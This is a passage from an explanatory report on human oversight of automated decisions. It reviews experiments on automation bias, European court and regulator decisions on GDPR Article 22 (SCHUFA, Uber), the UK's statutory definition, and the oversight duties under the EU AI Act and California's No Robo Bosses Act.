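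One group of 74 judged each defendant first, choosing a high, medium or low probability of guilt. They then saw the rating and could confirm or change it. The other 76 took the same steps in the opposite order, so they gave their own judgement after the rating had left the screen. These are the shares who got the third case right:

| | Judged first | Saw the rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, rating not on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
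| Confirming or changing the rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The top row shows that the wrong rating influenced people, since those who had seen it did much worse than those who hadn't. But the group that judged first had given only a provisional answer. After they saw the wrong rating, the number who were right fell from 49 to 32, and the difference between the groups in the bottom row is not statistically significant. The groups' last answers (43.2% and 36.8% correct) differ by about 6 points, with a margin of error of about 16. Judging first may have helped a little, but most of the advantage disappeared once people saw the advice.

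When participants had to confirm or change the wrong rating, only 25 of the 150 confirmed it, while 58 chose the right answer and 67 chose "medium". The correction rate was 83%, but only 39% of the decisions were right. Overriding wrong advice always gives the right answer in a yes-or-no decision, but with three options people can choose a rating between the one advised and the one the evidence supports. A defendant whom every witness clears can then end up with a "medium" probability of guilt.

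The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, nine cases and three wrong ratings. Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous statements to make the verdicts obvious, and participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average was 18 among people who had not seen the wrong rating and 28 among those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 without the wrong rating and 71 with it. The wrong rating moved the average by about ten points but did not reverse the verdict.

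Again, the order made no detectable difference once the rating was on screen. Of those who judged first, 31.3% got all three cases with wrong ratings right, compared with 29.5% of the others. This is a strict standard, since someone with a two-in-three chance of getting each case right would get all three right only about 30% of the time.

Correct advice helped in the first experiment. Among people who had seen the ratings, 63.2% judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who hadn't. The second experiment found no significant benefit, and Agudo and colleagues conclude that correct advice is less useful than it may seem, while wrong advice is harmful. But this may be because the cases were easy. When the witnesses make the answer obvious, correct advice adds little, but wrong advice can still lead people to the wrong answer.

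### Doctors using software that stopped working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tried the same remedy on people with relevant training. They asked 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right for the first ten sounds, 60% for the second ten, 50% for the third ten and none for the last ten. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw each recommendation before answering. The others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation.

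The doctors' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. On the last ten, doctors who answered before seeing the recommendation got 52% right, while those who saw it first got 65% right. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The 13-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. It is better evidence that answering first failed as a remedy, since a benefit of more than two or three points would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

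Every recommendation for the last ten sounds was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the doctors' accuracy on these sounds is also their correction rate. They rejected 58% of the wrong recommendations, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The second group's answers before seeing the AI's advice did not get significantly worse during the experiment. These doctors could still classify the sounds about as well as before, but the advice led them to change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

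Their confidence in their first answers did fall. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that doctors who had read about the 96% accuracy doubted themselves rather than the software. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 reported a decline.

The first ten sounds showed the opposite problem. The software was right about 90% of them, and the doctors who used it were right about 81%. They would have done better to accept every recommendation at the start and reject every one at the end, but they had to work out for themselves when the software's accuracy had changed.

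### Monitors who left the largest errors alone

A person who checks an automated system might add little in ordinary cases but still be worth having if they stop the worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova, who had earlier reviewed 118 experiments on automated advice, tested this in *Putting a human in the loop* (2024). They asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as their favourite subject and their family's socio-economic status. They also received a recommendation from a statistical model or another person, and earned more for accurate predictions. For 108 participants, the recommendation automatically became their prediction, while the other 184 could adjust it.

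Those who could adjust the recommendations did so 63% of the time, so they weren't simply accepting them. But their predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for the group that couldn't make adjustments. They adjusted only 60% of the worst quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, and 64% of the rest. Their adjustments were also smaller for the worst quarter, averaging 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the rest. If a student ranked at the 80th percentile but the recommendation was 50, a monitor who adjusted it in the right direction might therefore move it to 60. The pattern was the same whether the recommendation came from the model or a person.

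The monitors probably couldn't find the worst errors because they had only the nine facts that the model used. A gifted student with an unpromising profile looks the same on paper as a weak one, so the recommendation will be far too low and the monitor will have no way to tell. This explains why the monitors didn't concentrate on the worst recommendations, but not why they adjusted them slightly less often than the rest. That difference may not hold for other students, because all participants saw the same 20 profiles and the worst quarter of recommendations came from only about five of them.

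### Two scores for the same applicant

Two equally accurate models can score the same person differently, for example because their developers used data from different years. If officials follow the score, what happens to that person depends on which model was chosen. Lee and colleagues tested whether this happens at a selective American university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained one model on the previous year's admissions decisions and another on the previous two years'. Each model scored applicants' chance of admission from 1 to 10.

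The models' scores differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants, usually by one or two points. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. This avoided the ethical problem of deliberately lowering the scores shown to officers.

Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could be zero. There was also no consistent effect when the two scores were far apart, or when at least one was a 9 or 10. On this evidence, most of the arbitrary variation in scores did not affect the officers' admission decisions.

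Lee and colleagues can rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would change their chances by a quarter and the outcome for about 140 people. The experiment shows that officers weren't copying the score, but the score may still have influenced them modestly.

It also can't show whether officers considered the score and discounted small differences, or ignored it. The models predicted the university's own decisions, so if the predictions were good, applicants with higher scores would get in more often even if nobody had seen the scores. Lee and colleagues found this pattern, but it doesn't support their claim that the scores were consequential. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, with no cut-off, and officers could read recommendation letters that the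 models lacked. If officers ignored the score, the choice of model did no harm, but the software was also of little use to them.

### Why the results differ

People can reliably reject wrong advice only if they have other evidence that it is wrong. Allegheny's hotline staff could see a family's earlier reports when the screen displayed a low score, whereas the people monitoring in Sele and Chugunova's study had no such evidence. The doctors who listened to heart sounds were in between, because they had their own evidence but had to rely on their hearing to judge it.

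Expertise reduces the harm from wrong advice but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

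The way a system fails also affects whether anyone notices. Suppose a doctor working alone classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly, and her mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If the software is 90% reliable, they will disagree about roughly three sounds in ten. At 60% reliability they will disagree about four, at 50% about five, and at zero about eight. She could easily miss a rise from three to five. She would probably notice a jump to eight, but if she still believes the 96% figure, she may conclude that her own hearing is at fault.

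A system's earlier success can make this worse. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on a system became worse at detecting even its obvious errors. The simulated AI in the mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which may have had the same effect.

Schlicker and colleagues can't isolate the effect of a sudden failure, because every doctor went through the same decline in the same order. For the last ten sounds, they also paired each sound with an image from a different recording, as an extra warning that something was wrong. The admissions experiment can't show how the officers would have responded to a sudden fault, because its models never broke down.

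Committing to a first answer can also affect how people use advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The child welfare teams in Douglas County likewise formed a view before looking at the score, and almost always kept that view afterward.

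Whether such stubbornness is useful depends on who tends to be right when the two disagree. For a yes-or-no question, let *h* be the person's accuracy and *a* the software's, and assume that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the probability that the software is right is

*a*(1 − *h*) / (*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)).

When a person who is right 80% of the time disagrees with software that is right 90% of the time, the software is right in 69% of cases, assuming two possible answers and independent errors. A person who sticks to their first answer is therefore usually wrong. If the software's accuracy drops to 60%, it is right in only 27% of disagreements, and the person does better to keep their first answer.

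A trial with a stronger AI is broadly consistent with this. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4, and planted no errors in its advice. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using ordinary reference sources. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Doctors who answered first had to paste their answers into the software, and the transcripts suggested that the AI's supposedly independent analysis partly reflected those answers.

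Answering first didn't help the heart-sound doctors once the software had become worse than they were, though by the same reasoning it should have. They gave up too many of their right answers, perhaps because they lacked confidence in them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident, and 35.9% when they were most confident. The experiment had only 27 participants, and the researchers did not vary confidence experimentally, but the result suggests that answering first protects people from bad advice mainly when they are confident in their answer.

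Nearly half of the heart-sound participants had no professional experience, whereas Fogliato and colleagues studied practicing radiologists. That might explain why only the radiologists stuck to their answers, although Schlicker and colleagues found that experience made no difference among their own participants.

### Superiors and targets

Better incentives won't help people who can't tell which advice is wrong. The experiments with defendants, heart sounds and maths scores had no supervisor who could penalise an override. Sele and Chugunova's participants lost the same amount of money for an error of a given size whether they had followed the recommendation or changed it. The penalties for a mistaken override (*O*) and a mistaken acceptance (*F*) were therefore equal, yet participants still intervened least when the recommendation was most wrong.

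The admissions officers were doing their real jobs, but in an office that expected them to use their own judgement. Lee and colleagues say the results could be very different in institutions that reward mechanical compliance.

Agudo and colleagues modelled their two-button screen on RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. Officials there reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, which Agudo and colleagues contrast with the low obedience in their experiments. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 3.2% covers all of RisCanvi's advice and the experimental figures cover only wrong advice. But the officials do face an obstacle to overriding the advice that the participants didn't, because a colleague must approve any change.

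Spatola argues that productivity targets, scarce time and approval by superiors can make it rational to defer to software. His article is an opinion piece, but naviHealth's 1% target is a good example of what he means. Judging first might change what a case manager believed about a patient, but if she wrote "needs 30 days" and then saw a prediction of 17, the extra 13 days would still count against her.

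Being watched could also make people less willing to follow advice. In the experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an HR evaluator could see how much some workers relied on an AI's recommendations, but not how much others did. The paper treats workers' concern for their image as an obstacle to using AI.

Recording first answers would at least let an organisation count how often people changed their minds after seeing the advice, and check whether the changes were improvements. Recording them might also raise *F*, because an official who wrote "no sign of fraud" and then referred the claimant anyway would have a discrepancy to explain. But if the supervisors who enforce a target can also read the first answers, staff may learn to guess what the software will recommend and write that down.

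## European data protection law: the SCHUFA and Uber cases

Under European data protection law, a decision can count as automated even if a person signed it. Whether it does depends largely on how courts read the word "solely" in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Austria's employment service spent five years in court over this article.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

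Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

The GDPR makes an exception if an automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene, give their side, and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

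If "solely" is read literally, Article 22 no longer applies once an official has signed the decision, and this can leave people worse off. Suppose two lenders use the same software. The first refuses applicants automatically under the contract exception, so they can ask for a human review and an explanation. The second pays a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal. Its applicants get the same refusals but have neither right, because the clerk's click means the decision is no longer solely automated.

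### What regulators expect of the human

European regulators rejected the literal reading before the GDPR took effect. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), finalised in February 2018, came from the Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the main passage. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and the person doing it must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

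These requirements cover much of what a decision-maker needs to be really free, but the passage includes nothing about time or penalties. If naviHealth's case managers had worked in Europe, they could have read the patient's notes and asked for more days, although every extra day counted against their target. A company might argue that such staff have authority and competence. A patient's lawyer would then have to persuade a court that people who may lose their jobs for using their authority don't really have it.

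The example of routinely applied profiles closely resembles the Polish job centres. Clerks there rarely made changes, but that wouldn't settle the legal question, because the guidelines are about actual influence and clerks may also have influenced the result through the interview answers.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tried to be more specific in a 2025 draft for public comment, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention*. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the draft would require reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. The second requirement is much harder to meet, because a job description can show that officials have authority but not that they use it when they should. To show that, an organisation would need something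 like the rate at which officials correct the algorithm.

The *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, also covers working conditions. It recommends training staff on known failures and on "excessive trust" in the system, and reconsidering the oversight arrangements whenever the software changes. In the flight-simulator experiments, a lesson on automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission, which gives the training some support. Reconsidering oversight after an update also makes sense, because people may otherwise keep trusting an accuracy figure that no longer holds, as the heart-sound doctors perhaps did.

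The checklist also recommends looking for the causes of failures, "not scapegoating". Staff would find it easier to override the software if this policy covered mistaken overrides. They would find it harder if managers forgave only those who had followed the software.

### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that collects information on consumers and sells credit scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its scoring method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients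 made the actual decisions about contracts.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether producing a credit score was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

On a literal reading, Article 22 applied to neither SCHUFA nor the bank. SCHUFA had calculated the score automatically, but the bank had refused the loan through an employee, according to Noguera in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*. She writes that companies had generally understood that human involvement at the last step kept them outside Article 22.

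The Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023. It divided Article 22(1) into three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the Court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score, so this was easily satisfied.
3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Here the Court relied on a factual finding by the Wiesbaden court, that an insufficient score leads the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

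The Court concluded that producing the score is itself automated individual decision-making when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. Article 22 then prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and the Court left that question for them to decide.

The Court also argued that any other reading would leave a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score to OQ, and the bank generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

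The Court located the decision at the scoring stage, where no human was involved. The judgment doesn't mention a bank employee, so it makes no finding that one simply followed the score. Giving loan officers more time or better training therefore changes the score's legal position only if they come to rely on it less.

### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court set no percentage. Besides "draws strongly" and "in almost all cases", it wrote that the score played "a determining role". MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* takes this to mean a role that is decisive without being exclusive, and notes that the national court has to assess it. The three phrases can point in different directions, as an invented bank with 10,000 applicants and a minimum score shows:

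| | Score below minimum | Score above minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Refused | 970 | 3,600 |
| Accepted | 30 | 5,400 |

An applicant who scores below the minimum has only a 3% chance of a loan, and the Wiesbaden finding was about applicants in that position. If a score below the minimum counts as advice to refuse and one above it as advice to accept, the bank's overall agreement rate is (970 + 5,400) / 10,000, or about 64%. That figure makes the bank seem to exercise a lot of independent judgement, but most of the disagreement comes from refusing people with good scores because of their income or debts.

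In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, data protection lawyers Ruth Boardman and Nils Lölfing read the ruling narrowly, arguing that Article 22 doesn't cover the scoring if lenders give significant weight to other factors. They add that credit agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to rely on the score alone, so they consider the ruling's premise questionable.

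The invented bank gives a lot of weight to other factors, but only for applicants who reach the minimum score. It would have a good case under the lawyers' reading. But the other factors made almost no difference to the people it refused because of a low score, and the Court's reasoning fits their situation well. A contract clause doesn't prove much either, because it records what a lender agreed to do, which may differ from what its loan officers do.

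The lawyers have a stronger point about the evidence. The Court took the finding about refusals from the Wiesbaden court, and the judgment gives no figures to support it. Even if banks refused 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, that wouldn't prove that the scores caused the refusals. These applicants may also have low incomes and unpaid debts, so a loan officer who never saw the scores might have refused many of them anyway. If the officer would have refused 900, the scores added 70 refusals, but if the officer would have refused only 300, they added 670. A bank could find out by hiding the score from its loan officers for a random sample of applications, but it has little reason to look for evidence that might bring the score under Article 22.

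### Who has to prove it?

The court did not say directly who must prove how strongly a lender relies on a score. It did repeat that the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that their processing of personal data complies with the regulation's basic principles. This suggests that the company, rather than the consumer, should have to produce the evidence. That also makes practical sense, because OQ knew only about her own refusal, and only the lenders' records could show what happened to everybody else with a low score.

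SCHUFA doesn't have those records either, unless its clients share them. Nathan Genicot points out in the Verfassungsblog article that the same score could be a decision when one bank buys it and only information when another does. The agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know how a buyer will use the score. Employers and insurers use credit scores too.

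Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision as one solution. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, whatever the buyer does with them. The comparison supports a general right to an explanation better than his solution, because Article 22 also prohibits the processing unless an exception applies. That seems excessive for a score that a lender barely looks at. A less drastic approach would be for agencies to require their clients to report how often they lend to people with low scores.

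The dispute seems to have helped consumers get explanations. PPC Land reports that in November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it calculates individual scores.

### Scores that an organisation makes for itself

Unlike SCHUFA, a benefit office that calculates its own scores also makes the decision, so a claimant who wants an explanation knows whom to ask. The Court's argument about a gap in protection expressly concerned a situation with three parties, and its answer to the Wiesbaden court also mentions a third party. Boardman and Lölfing think it may be possible to treat situations without this gap differently.

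But the rest of the Court's reasoning applies just as well when one organisation both produces and uses the score. If "decision" is broad enough to include a credit score, it can include a fraud score. A claimant whose low or high score nearly always determines the outcome is just as affected when the office wrote the software itself. Austria's highest administrative court applied SCHUFA to the employment service's job-chance score, although the service planned to use the score itself. Courts in other countries needn't follow that reading, but it prevents an organisation from escaping the ruling by building a scoring system instead of buying scores.

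When the same organisation produces the score and makes the decision, a claimant may be able to argue both that the official's review was a token gesture and that the score had already determined the outcome. The first argument depends on the official's authority, competence and attention to the file, and the second on what happens to people with that score. If a conscientious official almost always follows the score, the organisation might defeat the first argument and still lose on the second.

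### The Amsterdam ruling on Uber's reviewers

The first kind of argument succeeded against Uber. The company uses software to detect suspected fraud by drivers and can deactivate their accounts, which stops them from earning through the app. The App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data, supported drivers who challenged such deactivations in the Dutch courts. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and that the deactivations were therefore automated decisions.

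SCHUFA concerned a score and how lenders used it, whereas the Amsterdam judges assessed the human review. Article 22 still applied to Uber even though people were involved in the process. A company in that position would need evidence of what its reviewers did, such as which records they examined, whether they heard the driver's side, and how many drivers they cleared after the software had flagged them. The number of drivers cleared would be the most useful evidence, though a company could inflate it.

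The drivers also wanted to know how Uber's system reached its conclusions. *Uber fined €584,000 in robo-firing case for lack of transparency* reports that an Amsterdam court later penalised the company for not complying with an order to explain its automated decisions, including the reasons for dismissal. Without that information, drivers had difficulty challenging the decisions. Missing information can also weaken a human review, because a reviewer who sees only "suspected fraud" may not realise that the driver took a supposed detour to avoid a closed road, and a driver who isn't told about the detour can't explain it.

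### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The AP handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, gives the period of the conduct as 2018 to 2022.

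The fine covers three kinds of deactivation, which the French regulator lists in the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026):

- temporary deactivation for suspected fraud
- temporary deactivation for low customer ratings
- permanent deactivation for low customer ratings

The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. According to the EDPB summary, Uber has since stopped the violations.

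The CNIL explains that the deactivations counted as automated because of "the complete absence of human intervention". Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". She meant before the driver lost any income, so in her view a chance to complain afterwards wasn't enough.

The fine doesn't help much in deciding what counts as a meaningful review, because if nobody looked at these cases, the AP didn't have to consider whether anyone had looked at them properly. The Amsterdam ruling involved much less money, but it is the better precedent for an office where an official signs every decision.

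Uber says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. But the AP says that software permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. If Uber can show on appeal that an employee handled those cases, the court may have to consider whether the employee's review was meaningful, a question the AP didn't have to address given its own findings.

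Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year out of several and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, would be misleading. The AP also based the fine on turnover, not on the number of drivers affected. PPC Land puts Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025 at about €44.5 billion, so the fine is about 1.85% of turnover. The legal maximum is 4%.

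Uber has appealed, so the amount could well change. There was no final court decision as of the EDPB's summary, dated 8 October 2026. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced until then.

### The UK's statutory definition

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of Article 22. The new Article 22A, as quoted in *Meaningful human involvement* by the ICO, the data protection regulator, treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Parliament put into statute roughly what European regulators had said in guidelines, so a British lender can't argue that "solely" means no human took part at all.

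The sentence still leaves "meaningful" to interpretation. The ICO's main test is whether a human has real influence over the decision before it is applied, and has "the authority, discretion and competence to alter it". The addition of discretion is useful because a caseworker may have the authority and knowledge to change a result, but be under instructions to do so only when a document is missing. Because the influence must come before the decision is applied, an appeals team doesn't turn an automated decision into a human one. Like the European guidelines, though, the ICO's test doesn't mention time or freedom from penalties, and a company and a trade union would probably disagree about whether "real influence" includes them.

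The Act made the definition explicit, but it also gave organisations more room to decide without a human. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), by the British law firm Mills & Reeve, explains that a company can now rely on its "legitimate interests" as a lawful basis for an automated decision, which it can't do under the EU rules. The company must provide safeguards, such as telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain a human review. The firm cautions that Uber's process wouldn't necessarily have been legal in the UK.

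This weakens the incentive to hire people just to click "confirm". A company that can lawfully automate a decision can do so openly and spend the money saved on fewer, proper reviews. Whether that is better for the people affected depends on how good the original reviewers were and how many people contest the decisions.

Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions, of which 10,000 are wrong. If 5% of the people wrongly treated ask for a review, and careful reviewers correct 80% of those cases, 400 decisions are corrected. Officials who checked every case as badly as those in the imaginary office A would correct about 700 decisions but make about 4,200 right ones wrong, so removing their checks would reduce the number of errors. Officials as good as those in office B would correct more than 3,300 and make no new errors, and reviewing any realistic number of complaints would not make up for losing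 them.

Nearly two in five Dutch residents also didn't know that they have a right to human intervention when an automated system decides about them, according to an AP survey reported by PPC Land. Even those who ask for it and win may have gone without pay in the meantime, as a suspended driver does.

### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission proposed its own revision in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. According to PPC Land, it would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. The Court of Justice already treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it, so the change might matter less in practice than its wording suggests.

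A change to the contract exception could have larger effects. At present, an applicant can argue that a lender didn't need to automate a refusal because an employee could have decided instead. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could decide would no longer prevent an organisation from fully automating the decision.

PPC Land argues that this text would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct if it had been in force at the time. That is plausible for the deactivations, since Uber could more easily have argued that they were necessary for its contracts with drivers. It is less clear that the text would have helped with the AP's other finding, that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions.

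The revision was still a proposal in August 2026. If the EU adopts it, a lender would have less reason to keep paying someone to confirm its software's refusals. The scores themselves could still fall under the new conditions because of the broad interpretation of "decision" in SCHUFA.

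## The EU AI Act and California's No Robo Bosses Act

Disputes about Article 22 of the GDPR tend to be about whether a person was involved enough in a decision that it doesn't count as automated. Two newer statutes regulate that involvement. The EU's AI Act lists what the people overseeing certain software must be able to do. California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, requires a human check before an employer disciplines or dismisses someone based mainly on software output. California's duties begin on 1 July 2027, and the EU's on 2 December 2027.

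### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The AI Act's detailed oversight duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists most of the relevant uses, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every system in those areas is high-risk. The Act calls the supplier of a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

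The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, puts the first set of duties on the provider. It must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
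- stop the system safely

These requirements mainly concern the product. A supplier of fraud-scoring software could largely meet them by showing what produced a score of 78, describing when the score is unreliable, and adding an override button. But people may still oversee such a product badly, as the heart-sound doctors did even though they could reject any recommendation.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets out deployers' duties, requires them to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". European data protection guidelines already mention authority and competence, so support is the interesting addition. The article doesn't define support, but in ordinary English it could include enough time, access to the original records, and a manager who accepts a well-founded override.

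Employers could counter with the next paragraph of Article 26, which preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. A company could argue that this freedom lets it decide caseloads. A worker's lawyer could reply that the employer must support its reviewers, even if it may choose how. Both readings are plausible, and the courts have not yet had the chance to interpret these duties.

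A provider could settle part of the argument by setting a minimum review time. Article 14 allows it to specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions required at least 15 minutes of review per case, an employer that allowed only five would have trouble defending itself. But customers often buy such software to save staff time, so a provider that insisted on 15 minutes would probably lose sales to one that didn't.

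### When a supplier calls its tool "advisory"

These duties don't apply to every system on the Annex III list. The third paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 6* exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must be intended for at least one of four things:

- a narrow procedural task
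- improving the result of work a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a task that prepares for an assessment

In the benefit office, sorting incoming post would be a narrow procedural task, and correcting the grammar of a finished letter would improve completed work. A supplier might also call fraud scoring a preparatory task, because the official still has to assess the claim.

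A supplier benefits from calling a system "advisory" because an exempt system carries none of the duties in Articles 14 and 26. The supplier also makes the first judgement about whether the tool influences decisions, and does so before any customer has used it, so even an honest supplier could get it wrong. It must document its assessment, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to the authorities if they ask, but Article 6 doesn't require anyone to approve the assessment beforehand.

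Still, the label alone has no legal force. Article 14's warning about automation bias applies particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, so the Act clearly treats some advisory tools as high-risk. The exemption also never covers a listed system that profiles people. In EU law, *profiling* means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, such as their performance at work. A score for an individual worker would normally fall under this rule, however the software presented it.

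The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published for comment, stress that the high-risk category is limited to systems that pose a significant risk. But according to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems*, suppliers can't avoid the category under the draft by using disclaimers or narrow descriptions if customers will realistically use the product for a high-risk purpose.

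Tools that don't obviously evaluate anyone are harder cases. Software that summarises a claimant's documents looks preparatory, but an official who reads only the summary may refuse the claim because the summary left something out. Other tools may fall outside the Act altogether. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that not every automated decision-making system counts as AI under the Act. The Dutch rule engine Avola might not count, although the city that uses it calls it high risk.

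### The delay to December 2027

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation is already in force, unlike the proposed change to Article 22.

The delay could last much longer for software already on the market. If a provider launches a high-risk system before December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Under the regulation's preamble, the provider can keep selling the same model on these terms. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private employers have no such deadline. A warehouse company could therefore spend years using a system launched before December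 2027 without having to give its reviewers the "necessary support" required by Article 26.

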